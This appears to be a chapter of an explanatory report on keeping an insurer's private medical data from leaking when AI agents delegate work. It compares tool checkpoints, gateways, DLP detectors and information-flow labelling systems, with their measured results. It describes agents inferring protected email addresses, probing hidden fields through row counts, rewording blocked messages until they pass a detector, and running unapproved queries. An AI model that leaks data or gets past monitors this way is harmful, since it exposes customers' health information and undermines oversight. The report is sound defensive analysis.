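A network filter sees a claim only once the agent is sending it. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools can act earlier and keep a private field from reaching the model. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues built one, described in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). Their software translates each tool call into an operation on particular records and fields. It can refuse the call, narrow it, or remove fields from the result before the model reads it. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's builder can only reduce it.

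Researchers at the data company Redpanda compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that also had the checkpoint. They tested four models in simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In some tasks, the attacks adapted to the agent's responses. A trial failed if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% without the checkpoint and 0.2% with it.

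Part of that fall follows from the definition, since the checkpoint exists to keep protected data out of the context. The share of tasks that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although in a paired analysis the share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. Agents with only instructions had completed many tasks by using data they should not have seen.

Schneider's analysis would predict the remaining failures. In four final answers, an agent reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another trial, an agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering. Millstone and colleagues guarantee only that a removed field is absent from one run. That guarantee depends on complete mediation, and their checkpoint does not secure messages between agents.

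The insurer could use such a checkpoint to hide details of Jana Weber's earlier treatment from the claims agent when a claim does not require them. The agent could not then include them in any message. This would protect the details in all three delegations, including the one that ends on the supplier's machines, where the insurer has no filter.

### What a gateway costs

A gateway gathers valuable secrets in one place, since it holds the key to the insurer's provider account and every request passes through it in readable form. Anthropic's gateway also sends employees' machines settings that can include commands to run. Anthropic compares controlling the gateway's configuration to controlling a company's device management system, and leaves the security of the host to the customer. Claude Code refuses to sign in to a gateway at a public internet address unless an administrator has declared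 that address range part of the company's internal network.

A gateway can itself become the weak point. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, through the project's account on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned that the malicious code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. According to OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, the code in version 1.82.7 was in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server. The other malicious version was 1.82.8. Willison (2026) reports that the files collected by the malicious code included command histories, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

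The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the malicious versions were available for a little over five hours on 24 March, when people and automated systems were downloading LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day. In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that more than 2,500 organisations may have had credentials exposed. That figure counts possible exposure rather than confirmed theft, and it does not show how many gateways the attackers reached, because many programs include LiteLLM as a component without running it as a gateway.

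An insurer that had pinned its gateway to an older, tested version would not have installed the malicious one that day. But pinning also delays security patches until someone approves them. Anthropic recommends that customers pin the version of its gateway, verify the program's signature, and update it on the same schedule as other systems that hold important credentials.

The gateway also has to keep up with Claude Code, which gains features with each release. Anthropic warns that these features break if a gateway does not forward the new fields. Anthropic also explains that a web firewall's rules against malicious web code can match the tags in an agent's long instructions, so real sessions fail while short test requests pass. The insurer should therefore test its gateway with a full-length invented claim. It should also plan for outages, because Claude Code sessions that have signed in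 to Anthropic's gateway will not start when they cannot reach it.

If the insurer buys a gateway as an online service, the company that runs it also receives the medical reports. Like any other recipient, that company needs a processing agreement and a place in the catalogue of approved companies. The insurer can avoid this by running the gateway on its own machines, but then it has to secure the gateway itself.

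Anthropic's administrator guide recommends a gateway to customers who need a log of individual requests or want to route traffic by sensitivity. The American subsidiary, as a health insurer, fits that description well, but the same passage says that sessions through a gateway are not eligible for Anthropic's HIPAA configuration. The subsidiary could stop using the gateway for work that involves patients' data and rely on controls in the harness and the firewall. It could also keep the gateway and buy Claude through a cloud company, but it would need a written agreement with that company covering this use before sending any medical report through.

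## How much sensitive content does data loss prevention catch?

Once a gateway can read a message to the fraud supplier, data loss prevention (DLP) software can check whether the message contains something private. The software's *recall* is the share of sensitive items it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Software that flagged every message would have perfect recall, so a recall figure means little without a false positive rate.

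### How DLP recognises content

The oldest method looks for patterns. An administrator writes a *regular expression*, a formula that describes the shape of a piece of text, such as 16 digits in groups of four. Order numbers can have that shape too, so the software also checks whether the last digit follows from the others by the fixed rule used for payment card numbers. Only about one random number in ten passes. Patterns can also find "F32.1", the international code for a moderate depressive episode, but not "She was off work for most of autumn 2023 and saw a therapist every week", which would tell the supplier nearly as much about Jana Weber.

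In *exact matching*, the insurer supplies a list of customers' names, policy numbers and bank accounts from its records, and the software computes a *hash* of each, a short code derived from the value. The software then hashes the words and numbers in every outgoing message and looks for the same codes. This causes far fewer false alarms than patterns do, because a number has to belong to a real customer to be flagged. But it finds only values that are on the list and written in a form the software expects.

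*Fingerprinting* applies the same idea to documents. The software hashes overlapping runs of words, perhaps every run of eight, and measures how many of them a message shares with a protected document. Suppose the insurer has registered a confidential plan to stop selling travel policies in March. Fingerprinting would recognise a pasted paragraph of the plan even if someone had changed a few words. But agents often summarise documents, and a summary in new words shares almost no eight-word runs with the original.

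With *document labels*, a person or program marks a file as confidential, and a DLP rule acts on the mark without reading the content. This works equally well for a card number, a diagnosis or a plan, provided the label is correct and stays attached to the text. The label has no effect without a rule, and Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators of Microsoft's software that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" when no rule applies to that label.

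A *trained classifier* learns from examples that people have labelled. It can recognise a paraphrased diagnosis if the examples included similar sentences. A *language-model judge* checks whether the message complies with a written policy, such as "nothing about a customer's mental health unless the recipient handles that claim". In *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a SANS security institute paper, Davis (2026) set out to evaluate whether large and small language models can do this well. Davis argues that recognising sensitive data depends on context, but most detection in commercial DLP still relies on regular expressions or keywords.

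| Method | Card number | Paraphrased diagnosis | Unpublished plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Usually found | Missed | Missed, unless it contains a listed code name |
| Exact matching | Found if it is on the list | Missed | Missed |
| Fingerprints | Found only within a copied passage | Missed | Copied passages found, summaries mostly missed |
| Document labels | Found if the label is still attached | Found if the label is still attached | Found if the label is still attached |
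| Trained classifier | Unreliable without a pattern check | Found if it resembles the training examples | Found if it resembles the training examples |
| Language-model judge | Usually found | Often found | Found if the judge knows the plan is secret |

Even a very capable judge has trouble telling whether the plan is sensitive, because "We will stop selling travel policies in March" reads the same the day before the announcement and the day after. Someone has to tell the judge which plans are still secret. *RedactionBench*, a hand-annotated test from the network security company A10 Networks, is based on a similar observation about personal data, that the same phone number can be harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a patient's file.

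As with a hosted gateway, the company that hosts a judge receives every message the judge checks, including the ones it blocks.

### The Copilot labelling fault

In early 2026, a DLP product failed even though the emails were labelled correctly. Microsoft's Purview lets an organisation stop Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, from processing emails with certain labels. On 21 January, customers began reporting that Copilot's chat was summarising such emails anyway, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

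In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft said a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders (quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected.

People disagreed about how serious this was. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to privacy breaches. Microsoft told Windows Report, for *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its data protection policies "remained intact". Microsoft's account of who could see what is more precise, because the users had written the emails themselves. But customers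 had set the policy to keep those emails away from Copilot, and it failed to do so for at least two weeks.

A test of recall would not have revealed this fault, because the software had nothing to recognise. The label and the rule were both in place, and the error was in the code that should have connected them. An administrator could have found it by putting an invented confidential email in every folder and asking Copilot about each one. Bertram recommends comparing Copilot's answers to the same prompt before and after the rule takes effect, and lists citations, file titles and files uploaded with a prompt among the things that can still leak.

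### Controlled tests of detectors

To measure recall, researchers need messages whose sensitive content they already know. *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020) explains that real ones are hard to get because organisations hesitate to release sensitive data for research and usually try to redact it after an accidental release. Researchers have therefore used leaked or published collections, such as WikiLeaks documents and emails from the failed energy company Enron, or invented their own examples.

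In *PromptShield*, a master's thesis at Istanbul Technical University, Keleş (2026) built a classifier that checks an employee's prompt before it goes to a chatbot. A small language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a set of decision trees then votes on whether the prompt is safe, risky or confidential. Keleş trained the classifier on 900 invented prompts from personnel, finance and research departments, and tested it on 435 others.

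The classifier recognised 81% of the confidential prompts, 48% of the safe ones and 34% of the risky ones. Its overall accuracy was 72.9%. The thesis's results for each class and its weighted averages imply that about 77% of the test prompts were confidential, so a program that labelled every prompt confidential would have been more accurate.

By the same arithmetic, the classifier rated about 63 confidential prompts too low, which accounts for roughly half of its mistakes, although Keleş attributes most of the errors to confusion between safe and risky prompts. It also rated about a third of the other prompts confidential. The effect of a wrong rating depends on the policy. The thesis's sample policy lets finance staff send risky prompts without a warning, so they could send a confidential budget without one if the classifier rated it risky.

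The hard cases in the thesis resemble the paraphrased diagnosis. One prompt was a request to review salary distribution data for trends. Keleş had labelled it risky, but the classifier rated it safe; it contained no names or amounts. PromptShield's redaction tool removes names, dates, organisations and amounts of money, but a note that the writer's only direct report has underperformed would still identify the employee to a colleague. Keleş checked the redaction by reading examples and did not measure its recall.

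Language models have a related weakness. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of the comments that scientists leave in the source files of their papers, tested several models on 300 invented snippets, 200 sensitive and 100 harmless. Many models identified at least one kind of sensitive information in a snippet but struggled to identify every kind. One detection is enough for software that blocks the whole message, but software that removes only what it detects and sends the rest will still leak whatever it missed.

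A hundred harmless snippets are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that flagged none of them could plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 3%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

*DataSIR* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 131,890 original samples in 26 categories of sensitive data. It tests whether detectors still recognise the data after any of 21 format changes, which the researchers modelled on real attempts to evade DLP. The test is relevant even to an agent that isn't trying to hide anything, because it can make such changes when it turns a table into JSON or rewrites an account number without spaces.

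*Can Your Security Stack Handle AI?* (Roth, 2025), another SANS paper, reports a more favourable result. Roth attacked several AI platforms in a controlled environment to test how well DLP, access controls, logging and monitoring handled five categories of threat. The summary in SANS Technology Institute's *Research Review Journal* (2026) describes strong protection against privacy violations and data leakage, but alarming weaknesses against social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people. The summary rates the controls in words and gives no detection rates, so the insurer can't use it to estimate how many medical details would get through. It does suggest that ordinary controls can work well when traffic passes through them.

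Much of the newest testing comes from companies that sell detectors, such as Tonic.ai, which runs *PrivacyBench V2.5*. Each system must find the personal data in raw emails, Slack messages and documents and replace it with consistent invented data. Tonic's own product scored 95.3%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (90.1%), Claude Opus 5 (89.9%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (65.4%). These scores combine detection with the quality of the replacement, so they are not recall figures. For detection alone, Tonic reports an F1 score of 92.5% for its product. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged items that are sensitive.

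Tonic also won its earlier test, *AI model benchmarks*, in October 2025, reporting 96% recall and 97% precision for its product. Results for rival tools from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others varied between legal, medical and call-centre text. Tonic has published the data, answer key and scoring code for PrivacyBench, so outsiders can check the result. But it still chose the task, and a company builds its product for the task it considers important. The differences between the general models are probably more useful to the insurer than Tonic's lead, because they show that a judge running on a cheap model may miss much more than one running on an expensive model.

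### What surveys and vendor counts add

Surveys show how well DLP works in real organisations, as far as staff can tell. *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organisations had lost data, 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. The survey's sponsor, Jazz Security, sells an alternative to conventional DLP and calls the rule-based approach "broken".

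The 16% covers only each organisation's worst incident, and an incident usually becomes the worst because nothing stopped it. The figure doesn't measure recall, since it leaves out the hundreds of small leaks that DLP may have blocked. A more informative result is that only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to generative AI tools. Most of the others probably don't know how much their DLP misses in that traffic.

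Thiemann and Marsh (2025) surveyed 370 IT and cybersecurity professionals in the United States and Canada for *Reinventing Data Loss Prevention*, a report from the analyst firm Enterprise Strategy Group, which sells the full version to subscribers. They describe DLP products that produce many false positives and regular expressions that need constant maintenance, and they list health sciences data among the types that are hard to categorise. The respondents worked with identity security, which covers logins and permissions, so some may have known their company's DLP only second-hand.

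The same firm reports in *Gen AI Application Deployments Inhibited by Data Loss Risk* that 43% of enterprises had lost data through a generative AI application. It considers regular expressions adequate for known, structured types of personal data but poorly suited to intellectual property. This matches the table of methods above, where a card number is easy to detect and an unpublished plan is hard to detect.

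Vendors can also count what their products detect in customers' traffic, but those counts leave out whatever the products miss. ITWeb Brainstorm cites a 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, whose products recorded 410 million DLP violations involving ChatGPT in the previous year, up 99.3%. More ChatGPT users, more Zscaler customers and stricter rules would each raise that number, even if employees had become more careful.

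According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), an earlier Zscaler report covered 1.2 billion data exchanges and found 4.2 million violations across all AI applications in 2024. But a 99.3% rise to 410 million ChatGPT violations in 2025 would imply about 206 million in 2024 from ChatGPT alone, almost 50 times as many. The two reports must be counting different things. Neither figure can help the insurer estimate what share of its own leaks a Zscaler product would catch.

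### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when sensitive messages are rare. Suppose the insurer's agents send 10,000 messages a day, 1% of them contain something they shouldn't, and the detector has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

- Sensitive messages: 10,000 × 1% = 100, of which the detector catches 90 and misses 10.
- Harmless messages: 10,000 × 99% = 9,900, of which it wrongly flags 2%, or 198.
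- Alerts: 90 + 198 = 288, of which 31% are correct.

If each alert took five minutes to review, the insurer would need 24 hours of staff time every day, and more than two-thirds of it would go on harmless messages. Staff who see that many false alarms may stop reading carefully. If the insurer blocked flagged messages automatically instead, 198 harmless messages would fail each day and the tasks that depended on them would stall.

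Write *p* for the share of messages that are sensitive, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the false positive rate matters more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only ten correct alerts a day. Lowering the false positive rate from 2% to 0.9% would remove more than a hundred false alerts a day, and about half of the remaining alerts would be correct.

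The formula also shows why a classifier's precision in a test won't hold in daily use if sensitive messages are rarer there. In Keleş's test, 88% of the prompts that the classifier rated confidential were confidential, but so were about three-quarters of all the prompts. If the classifier had the same error rates on the insurer's traffic, it would catch 81 of the 100 sensitive messages and wrongly flag about 3,400 others, so only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

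### One secret in twenty messages

Agents exchange many messages during a task, so the same secret has many chances to leak. Suppose a detector has 95% recall and 20 messages about Jana Weber's claim mention her depression treatment. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of missing each message, the chance that it missed at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A detector's mistakes are rarely independent. If an agent sends 20 identical messages, a pattern rule will either catch them all or miss them all. Suppose the 95% comes from a detector that always catches 19 kinds of secret and never catches the twentieth, with each kind equally common. A secret of the twentieth kind gets through whether the agent sends it once or 20 times, so the risk for a secret chosen at random stays at 5%. When messages about one secret use similar words, the risk is probably between 5% and 64%.

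It could also be higher than 64%. If the agent gets an error when the detector blocks a message, it may reword the message and try again. It may do this without meaning to evade the detector, since rewording is a sensible response to a failed request. Each new version moves away from wording the detector recognises, and the agent stops as soon as one gets through. The harness can prevent this by treating a block as final and passing the claim to a person.

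Repetition is less of a problem if the insurer only wants to learn about leaks. An alert on any one of the 20 messages would lead an investigator to Weber's claim, so a detector that misses some copies could still reveal the leak, although the supplier would already have the information.

False alarms also build up over a task. With a 2% false positive rate and independent errors, a claim that needs 20 harmless messages has about a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. An insurer that blocked on every alert could interrupt about a third of such claims. Sending fewer messages per claim would reduce both problems.

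### From typed prompts to delegation messages

Most of this evidence concerns people typing prompts or writing documents. The results for card numbers and other fixed formats should still apply well to agents, because a valid number looks the same whoever wrote it. The base-rate arithmetic also applies, but the insurer would have to measure the share of sensitive messages in its own traffic. The Copilot fault applies directly because it was in the software around the model.

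Recall for free text is much less certain. Keleş's prompts imitate employees asking for help with a performance review or an invoice, whereas a delegation message may combine instructions, structured data and several pages of a hospital report. A classifier trained on short requests could do much worse on such a message, or it could do better because agents often write in full, orderly sentences. No published test appears to have measured a commercial DLP product's recall on messages between agents, or how often an agent rewords a blocked message until it passes.

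The closest result is from El Yagoubi and colleagues, who built a detector for AgentLeak that had 93% recall. But the researchers had invented the private data, so they could give the detector a complete list of it. The insurer has such a list for names and bank accounts, but not for everything a doctor might write in a letter. The detector's 4.8% false positive rate would also produce about 475 false alerts a day in the example with 10,000 messages.

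Warnings don't work for unattended agents. When PromptShield warns an employee, it shows the original prompt beside a redacted version and lets the employee decide what to do. The claims agent has no employee to warn, so the insurer has to choose in advance whether the software will block the message, hold it for an assessor or send a redacted version.

What the software catches also depends on which text it inspects. Bertram (2026) explains in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* that when Microsoft 365 Copilot needs fresh information, it writes a query from the user's prompt and sends it to an outside search service. Purview can block the search if the user's prompt matches a sensitive information type. For delegation, checking the user's prompt would be inadequate. An assessor might type only "check this claim for fraud", and the agent could then add the diagnosis from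 a file. The insurer needs to inspect the agent's finished message.

Some products now try to keep sensitive material from reaching the model. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans for Purview to exclude sensitive files and emails from the answers of Microsoft's Cowork agent (a different product from Anthropic's Cowork), even if nobody has labelled them. Microsoft expects to release this in January 2027. Purview will rely on an earlier classification of each file, so a medical letter the classifier missed would still reach the agent.

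For the insurer, DLP is most useful on messages to the outside fraud supplier. Exact matching can block a bank account or customer name that doesn't belong in the form, with few false alarms. A language-model judge under the insurer's control can check any free text and hold doubtful messages for an assessor. If the agent sends the supplier 200 messages a day, a 2% false positive rate means about four false alarms, which one person can easily review. The agent sends far more messages to a subagent at the approved provider, and these expose the data to no new company, so it makes sense to log alerts there and block only the clearest cases.

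Before relying on either detector, the insurer should test it on invented claims that give the same diagnosis as a code, in plain words and by implication. It should record recall separately for each form, because an average could hide a complete failure on implied diagnoses. Even if a detector caught all 300 implied diagnoses in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, and that estimate would apply only to wording similar to the test's.

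## Can restrictions travel with the data from one agent to the next?

DLP software has to determine from a message's wording whether it contains something private. The insurer can avoid much of this guesswork by marking data at its source. Everything in its medical records system is health data, however a doctor phrases it, so software can give each document that leaves the system an *information-flow label* stating who may receive it. Software outside the model then copies the label onto anything an agent makes from the document and checks it before a message goes out. This approach, called *information-flow control*, gives a paraphrased diagnosis the same label as the diagnostic code, because the software doesn't have to recognise either.

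### How labels combine

The idea goes back to a lattice model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the classic basis for this kind of control. Denning gave every file or variable a security class and set out which classes information may flow between. When a program mixes information from two classes, the result gets the least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. A lattice is an ordering in which any two classes can be combined this way. Software can check a flow using only the classes, without reading the content.

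For delegation, a label can be as simple as a list of permitted recipients. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use such lists and combine two of them by keeping only the recipients that appear on both. If R(x) is the set of recipients who may receive x, and an agent makes z from x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

The insurer's labels might work out like this:

| Data | Assessor | Approved model | Cheaper model | Fraud supplier |
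|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Itemised bill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Note comparing the bill with the policy limits | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Neither the cheaper model nor the supplier may receive the note, although each may receive one of the documents it is based on. Reading more documents can shorten the list of permitted recipients but never lengthen it.

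Labels can also record how much to trust data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which limits where data may go, from integrity, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. A customer's letter that tells the agent to send the claim file to a new address would have low integrity, so the harness could refuse to act on it.

### The insurer's medical report with a label

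Suppose the records system labels Jana Weber's hospital report "health, EU, approved models only". The harness turns this into a list of recipients that have a contract covering health data, process it in the EU and use a model on the allowlist. The claim then proceeds as follows:

1. The claims agent sends the report to the summarising subagent. The subagent's model is on the list, so the harness allows it.
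2. The subagent writes a summary, and the harness gives it the report's label without reading it.
3. The claims agent reads the summary, and its whole context takes on the label.
4. The agent asks the cheaper model to write the billing script and pastes in the summary, so that the model knows which treatments to expect.
5. The harness finds that the cheaper model is not on the list and refuses the call.

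The harness would have refused even if the agent had left the summary out. A model writes each message from its whole context, and software can't tell which documents influenced the wording. FIDES, a 2025 system that several later ones build on, therefore gives the context the combined label of everything the model has seen. A monitor that can judge only one run at a time needs this stricter rule. The rule also blocks a harmless request for a script based on invented figures, so the insurer should have the script written before the agent opens the medical report.

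*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, software that keeps a more detailed record. It builds a graph of every message, tool call and result, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Administrators write rules in Datalog, a language for logical deduction. One rule might define an event as carrying a secret if it is a sensitive file or depends on any event that carries a secret. A second could then block messages that carry secrets from leaving the organization. The graph spans agents, so these rules can block a parent agent's message to a supplier if a sensitive file that a subagent read may have influenced it.

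FORGE can also require each delegate to get its own approval. In a multi-agent system for assessing drug safety, each new agent session needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a government database. Agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way.

The timing of the check matters when a single tool call both reads restricted data and sends it out. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, for example, reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. The agent's context is still unrestricted when the call starts, so a monitor that checks only the current label allows it. APPA works out the label the call would produce and blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

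### Controlled release and placeholders

If labels could only block, the fraud check would stop once the claims agent read the medical report. *Controlled release*, also called declassification, is a deliberate exception that lets specified information go to a recipient the label excludes. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a release policy can specify what information goes out, who may release it, where and when.

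In APPA, an approval covers one exact message. The reviewer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Approval does not change the label on the agent's context, so the next message needs its own approval. If an assessor approved a form containing the dates and charges of Weber's stay, the agent could not use that approval to send a note about her depression treatment. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, if the monitor and its configuration are sound, a model cannot forge an approval or obtain one beyond the limits the organisation set for the reviewer.

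Reviewing every message by hand would be slow. For routine work, trusted software can replace names with *placeholder tokens* like those Reid and colleagues describe, so that the cheaper model receives "PERSON_1 was in hospital from 3 to 9 June" instead of Weber's name. The software keeps the list that links tokens to names and restores the name in the answer. The altered text gets a wider label, which an administrator has defined in advance for that particular replacement.

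If the software misses a name in a doctor's letter, the name goes out under the wider label. The diagnosis stays in the text even if the software catches every name, so the insurer should widen the label only for recipients it would trust with an unnamed patient's hospital record.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) automates the review. Its system, FlowSeal, has three levels: protected records at the top, the agent in the middle and outsiders at the bottom. A summary inherits the labels of all its sources. When the agent tries to send an outsider anything derived from a protected record, a separate model compares the records with the proposed message and returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". This checker isn't given the conversation, so outsiders can't influence it with what they say there.

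Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% achieved with the best prompt-based defence. They did much worse when they were supposed to share private data. Shim and colleagues found that agents using FlowSeal asked for consent less often, and even when the owner would have consented if asked, they delivered only 32.7% of the items, against 61% to 86% with four prompt-based defences. An insurer would probably switch the system off if its fraud checks failed that often.

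### Restrictions on what a delegate may do

A label shows whether data may reach a recipient, but not whether a particular subagent should be sending it. Tran-Truong and colleagues add a *grant* for each delegate, which lists the delegate's purpose, the labels it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may use and how many further layers of delegation it may start. A delegate can only pass on a grant that permits no more than its own. Cancelling a task invalidates every grant below it, so a subagent that resumes after the cancellation can't send anything.

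The subagent that summarises medical reports could have a grant that lets it read health data and return text to the claims agent, but not delegate further. It could not delegate to a translator, even if the medical report contained an instruction to do so.

In 45 attacked runs with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, private data leaked in 84% without grants and 20% with them. The agents completed all 45 harmless runs. In a separate scripted comparison, a plain list of permitted destinations also reduced leaks to 20%. But the grants blocked all ten attempts to act after a cancellation or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, all of which the plain list allowed.

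*MNC* extends control to what happens after a message arrives. The application prepares several possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare receipt, and the software picks the one with the lowest estimated risk that still lets the recipient do its job. It attaches terms that state the message's purpose, recipient and expiry, and whether anyone may forward it, log it or store it in memory. Anything made from the message must carry the same terms or stricter ones.

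The researchers tested this by sending identical text with and without enforceable terms. The terms cut the success rate of attempts at forbidden reuse from 99.9% to 0.4%, while 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. However, a plain monitor without the rest of the MNC design cut the rate to 0.8%, so most of the benefit came from having any enforcement.

Private facts stayed hidden mostly because the messages were short. With ordinary sharing, an attacker who read the agents' internal traffic identified the private fact 32.6 percentage points more often than one who saw only the public result. Both MNC and bare receipts with no enforceable terms cut this advantage to 3.5 points. Agents completed 37.3% of tasks with ordinary sharing, 52.8% with receipts and 56.7% with MNC. All three models in this test were small, and they may have completed more tasks because they had less to read.

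### At the supplier's door

These systems work among agents whose messages pass through the same monitor. *Agent libOS* states that it does not control a recipient after delivery. Lahjouji and Colaco describe *sticky policies*, conditions on use that travel with data between organisations. The insurer could attach one to a fraud check, such as "delete after 30 days, no other model". But the policy would bind the supplier's agent only if the supplier's software enforced it, and the insurer could not see whether it did.

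*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats sending data to a hosted service and sending it to a delegated reviewer as separate disclosures, each needing its own permission. Permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it on. By that reasoning, the company that hosts the supplier's model needs its own entry on the recipient list, even though the insurer's harness never contacts that company.

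### What is proved and what is assumed

The five main systems offer different guarantees:

| System | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FlowSeal (Shim and colleagues) | Proved: nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised outsider | The checker model makes no mistake, the records have labels and the tools work as described |
| DelegateGuard (Tran-Truong and colleagues) | Proved: every transfer falls within a chain of valid grants that starts with the user | The labels and the first grant are right, and every transfer passes the monitor |
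| Redpanda's tool checkpoint (Millstone and colleagues) | Proved: an agent's own policy can never widen what the data's owner allows | The checkpoint knows which agent is calling, sees every call and has an accurate description of each tool |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | By construction: an action that the rules forbid never runs | FORGE intercepts every action and records events and their links accurately |
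| *MNC* | By design, without a formal proof: reuse cannot widen a message's terms | The monitor sees every reuse, and the application issued the right terms |

None of these guarantees ensures that private data will not leak. The leak and completion rates were measured on particular models and tasks, and the conditions are easy to break. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as designed. Redpanda's test broke one of its own conditions because a simulated database mishandled combined filters in 116 trials. Excluding those trials lowered the estimated benefit only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 percentage points.

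Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor that does not check a message's content cannot stop a secret from leaving through a permitted destination that an attacker can read. The sender, purpose, labels and destination are the same whether the message is harmless or contains the secret, so the monitor must treat both alike. All the leaks that remained in their tests took this route, through public comments on code. In those tests the agents also declared their own labels, so a compromised agent could leave one off.

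The insurer's fraud supplier is a permitted destination of this kind. If the claims agent may send it free text labelled "claim details", a monitor that checks only labels will let that text through even if it mentions Weber's depression. The harness should therefore assign the labels itself, and a fixed form or a content check should limit what the message can contain.

### Too few labels, or too many

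Much of the data that agents handle arrives unlabeled. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers described the structure of their output. Without such a description, software can't label a diagnosis more strictly than the invoice number beside it.

APPA marks unlabelled data as unknown and lets the agent work with it, but blocks any transfer that depends on the missing label until an approved program supplies one. DelegateGuard by default keeps unlabelled data inside the organisation. The insurer could label everything in a claim folder as health data, including scanned letters that nobody has read. That is safe, but it would soon put the strictest label on almost everything the agent writes.

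Palumbo and colleagues measured what strict labels can cost. They used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which some documents contain hidden instructions from an attacker. All three set-ups below also repeated the user's request to the agent, a simple defence built into the test:

| Rules applied to a GPT-4o agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
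| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES-style labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules about where each detail of an action came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The labels on the whole context stopped nearly every attack but also blocked about half the work. The more precise rules allowed more than half of that blocked work and gave almost the same protection. Much of the work was blocked by labels for untrusted content, so labels for private data alone might block less. Someone has to write the more precise rules for each kind of action, which is easier for an insurer's single claims process than for a general office assistant.

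Another remedy is to keep the restricting document out of the main agent's context. APPA can start a disposable copy of the agent, let it read the document and accept only an answer in a fixed format, such as "bill matches treatment: yes, no or unclear". The main agent's context keeps its old label. The answer has its own label, so sending it to an excluded recipient still requires approval. In tests of APPA, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

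### Secrets the agent can work out

Labels follow data, so they don't cover a secret that the agent infers from data it was allowed to use. In Redpanda's tests, agents reconstructed four protected values in 1,065 trials with the full checkpoint, all of them email addresses. The agents combined a person's visible name with the company's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why they would not reveal the address.

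The agent that learned something from row counts could filter records by an email field it could not see. It asked how many addresses contained certain text and got two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". Each query was allowed on its own. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts or limiting the number of queries, but they tested neither.

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combined facts and inference across sessions, and they recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced control. This is reasonable when the facts being combined are labelled as sensitive. If the drug list and the hospital department are both marked as health data, anything the agent concludes from them is marked as health data too. But an invoice headed "psychiatric clinic" reveals health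 information even if it is labelled only "billing", so the insurer has to label documents by what a reader could learn from them.

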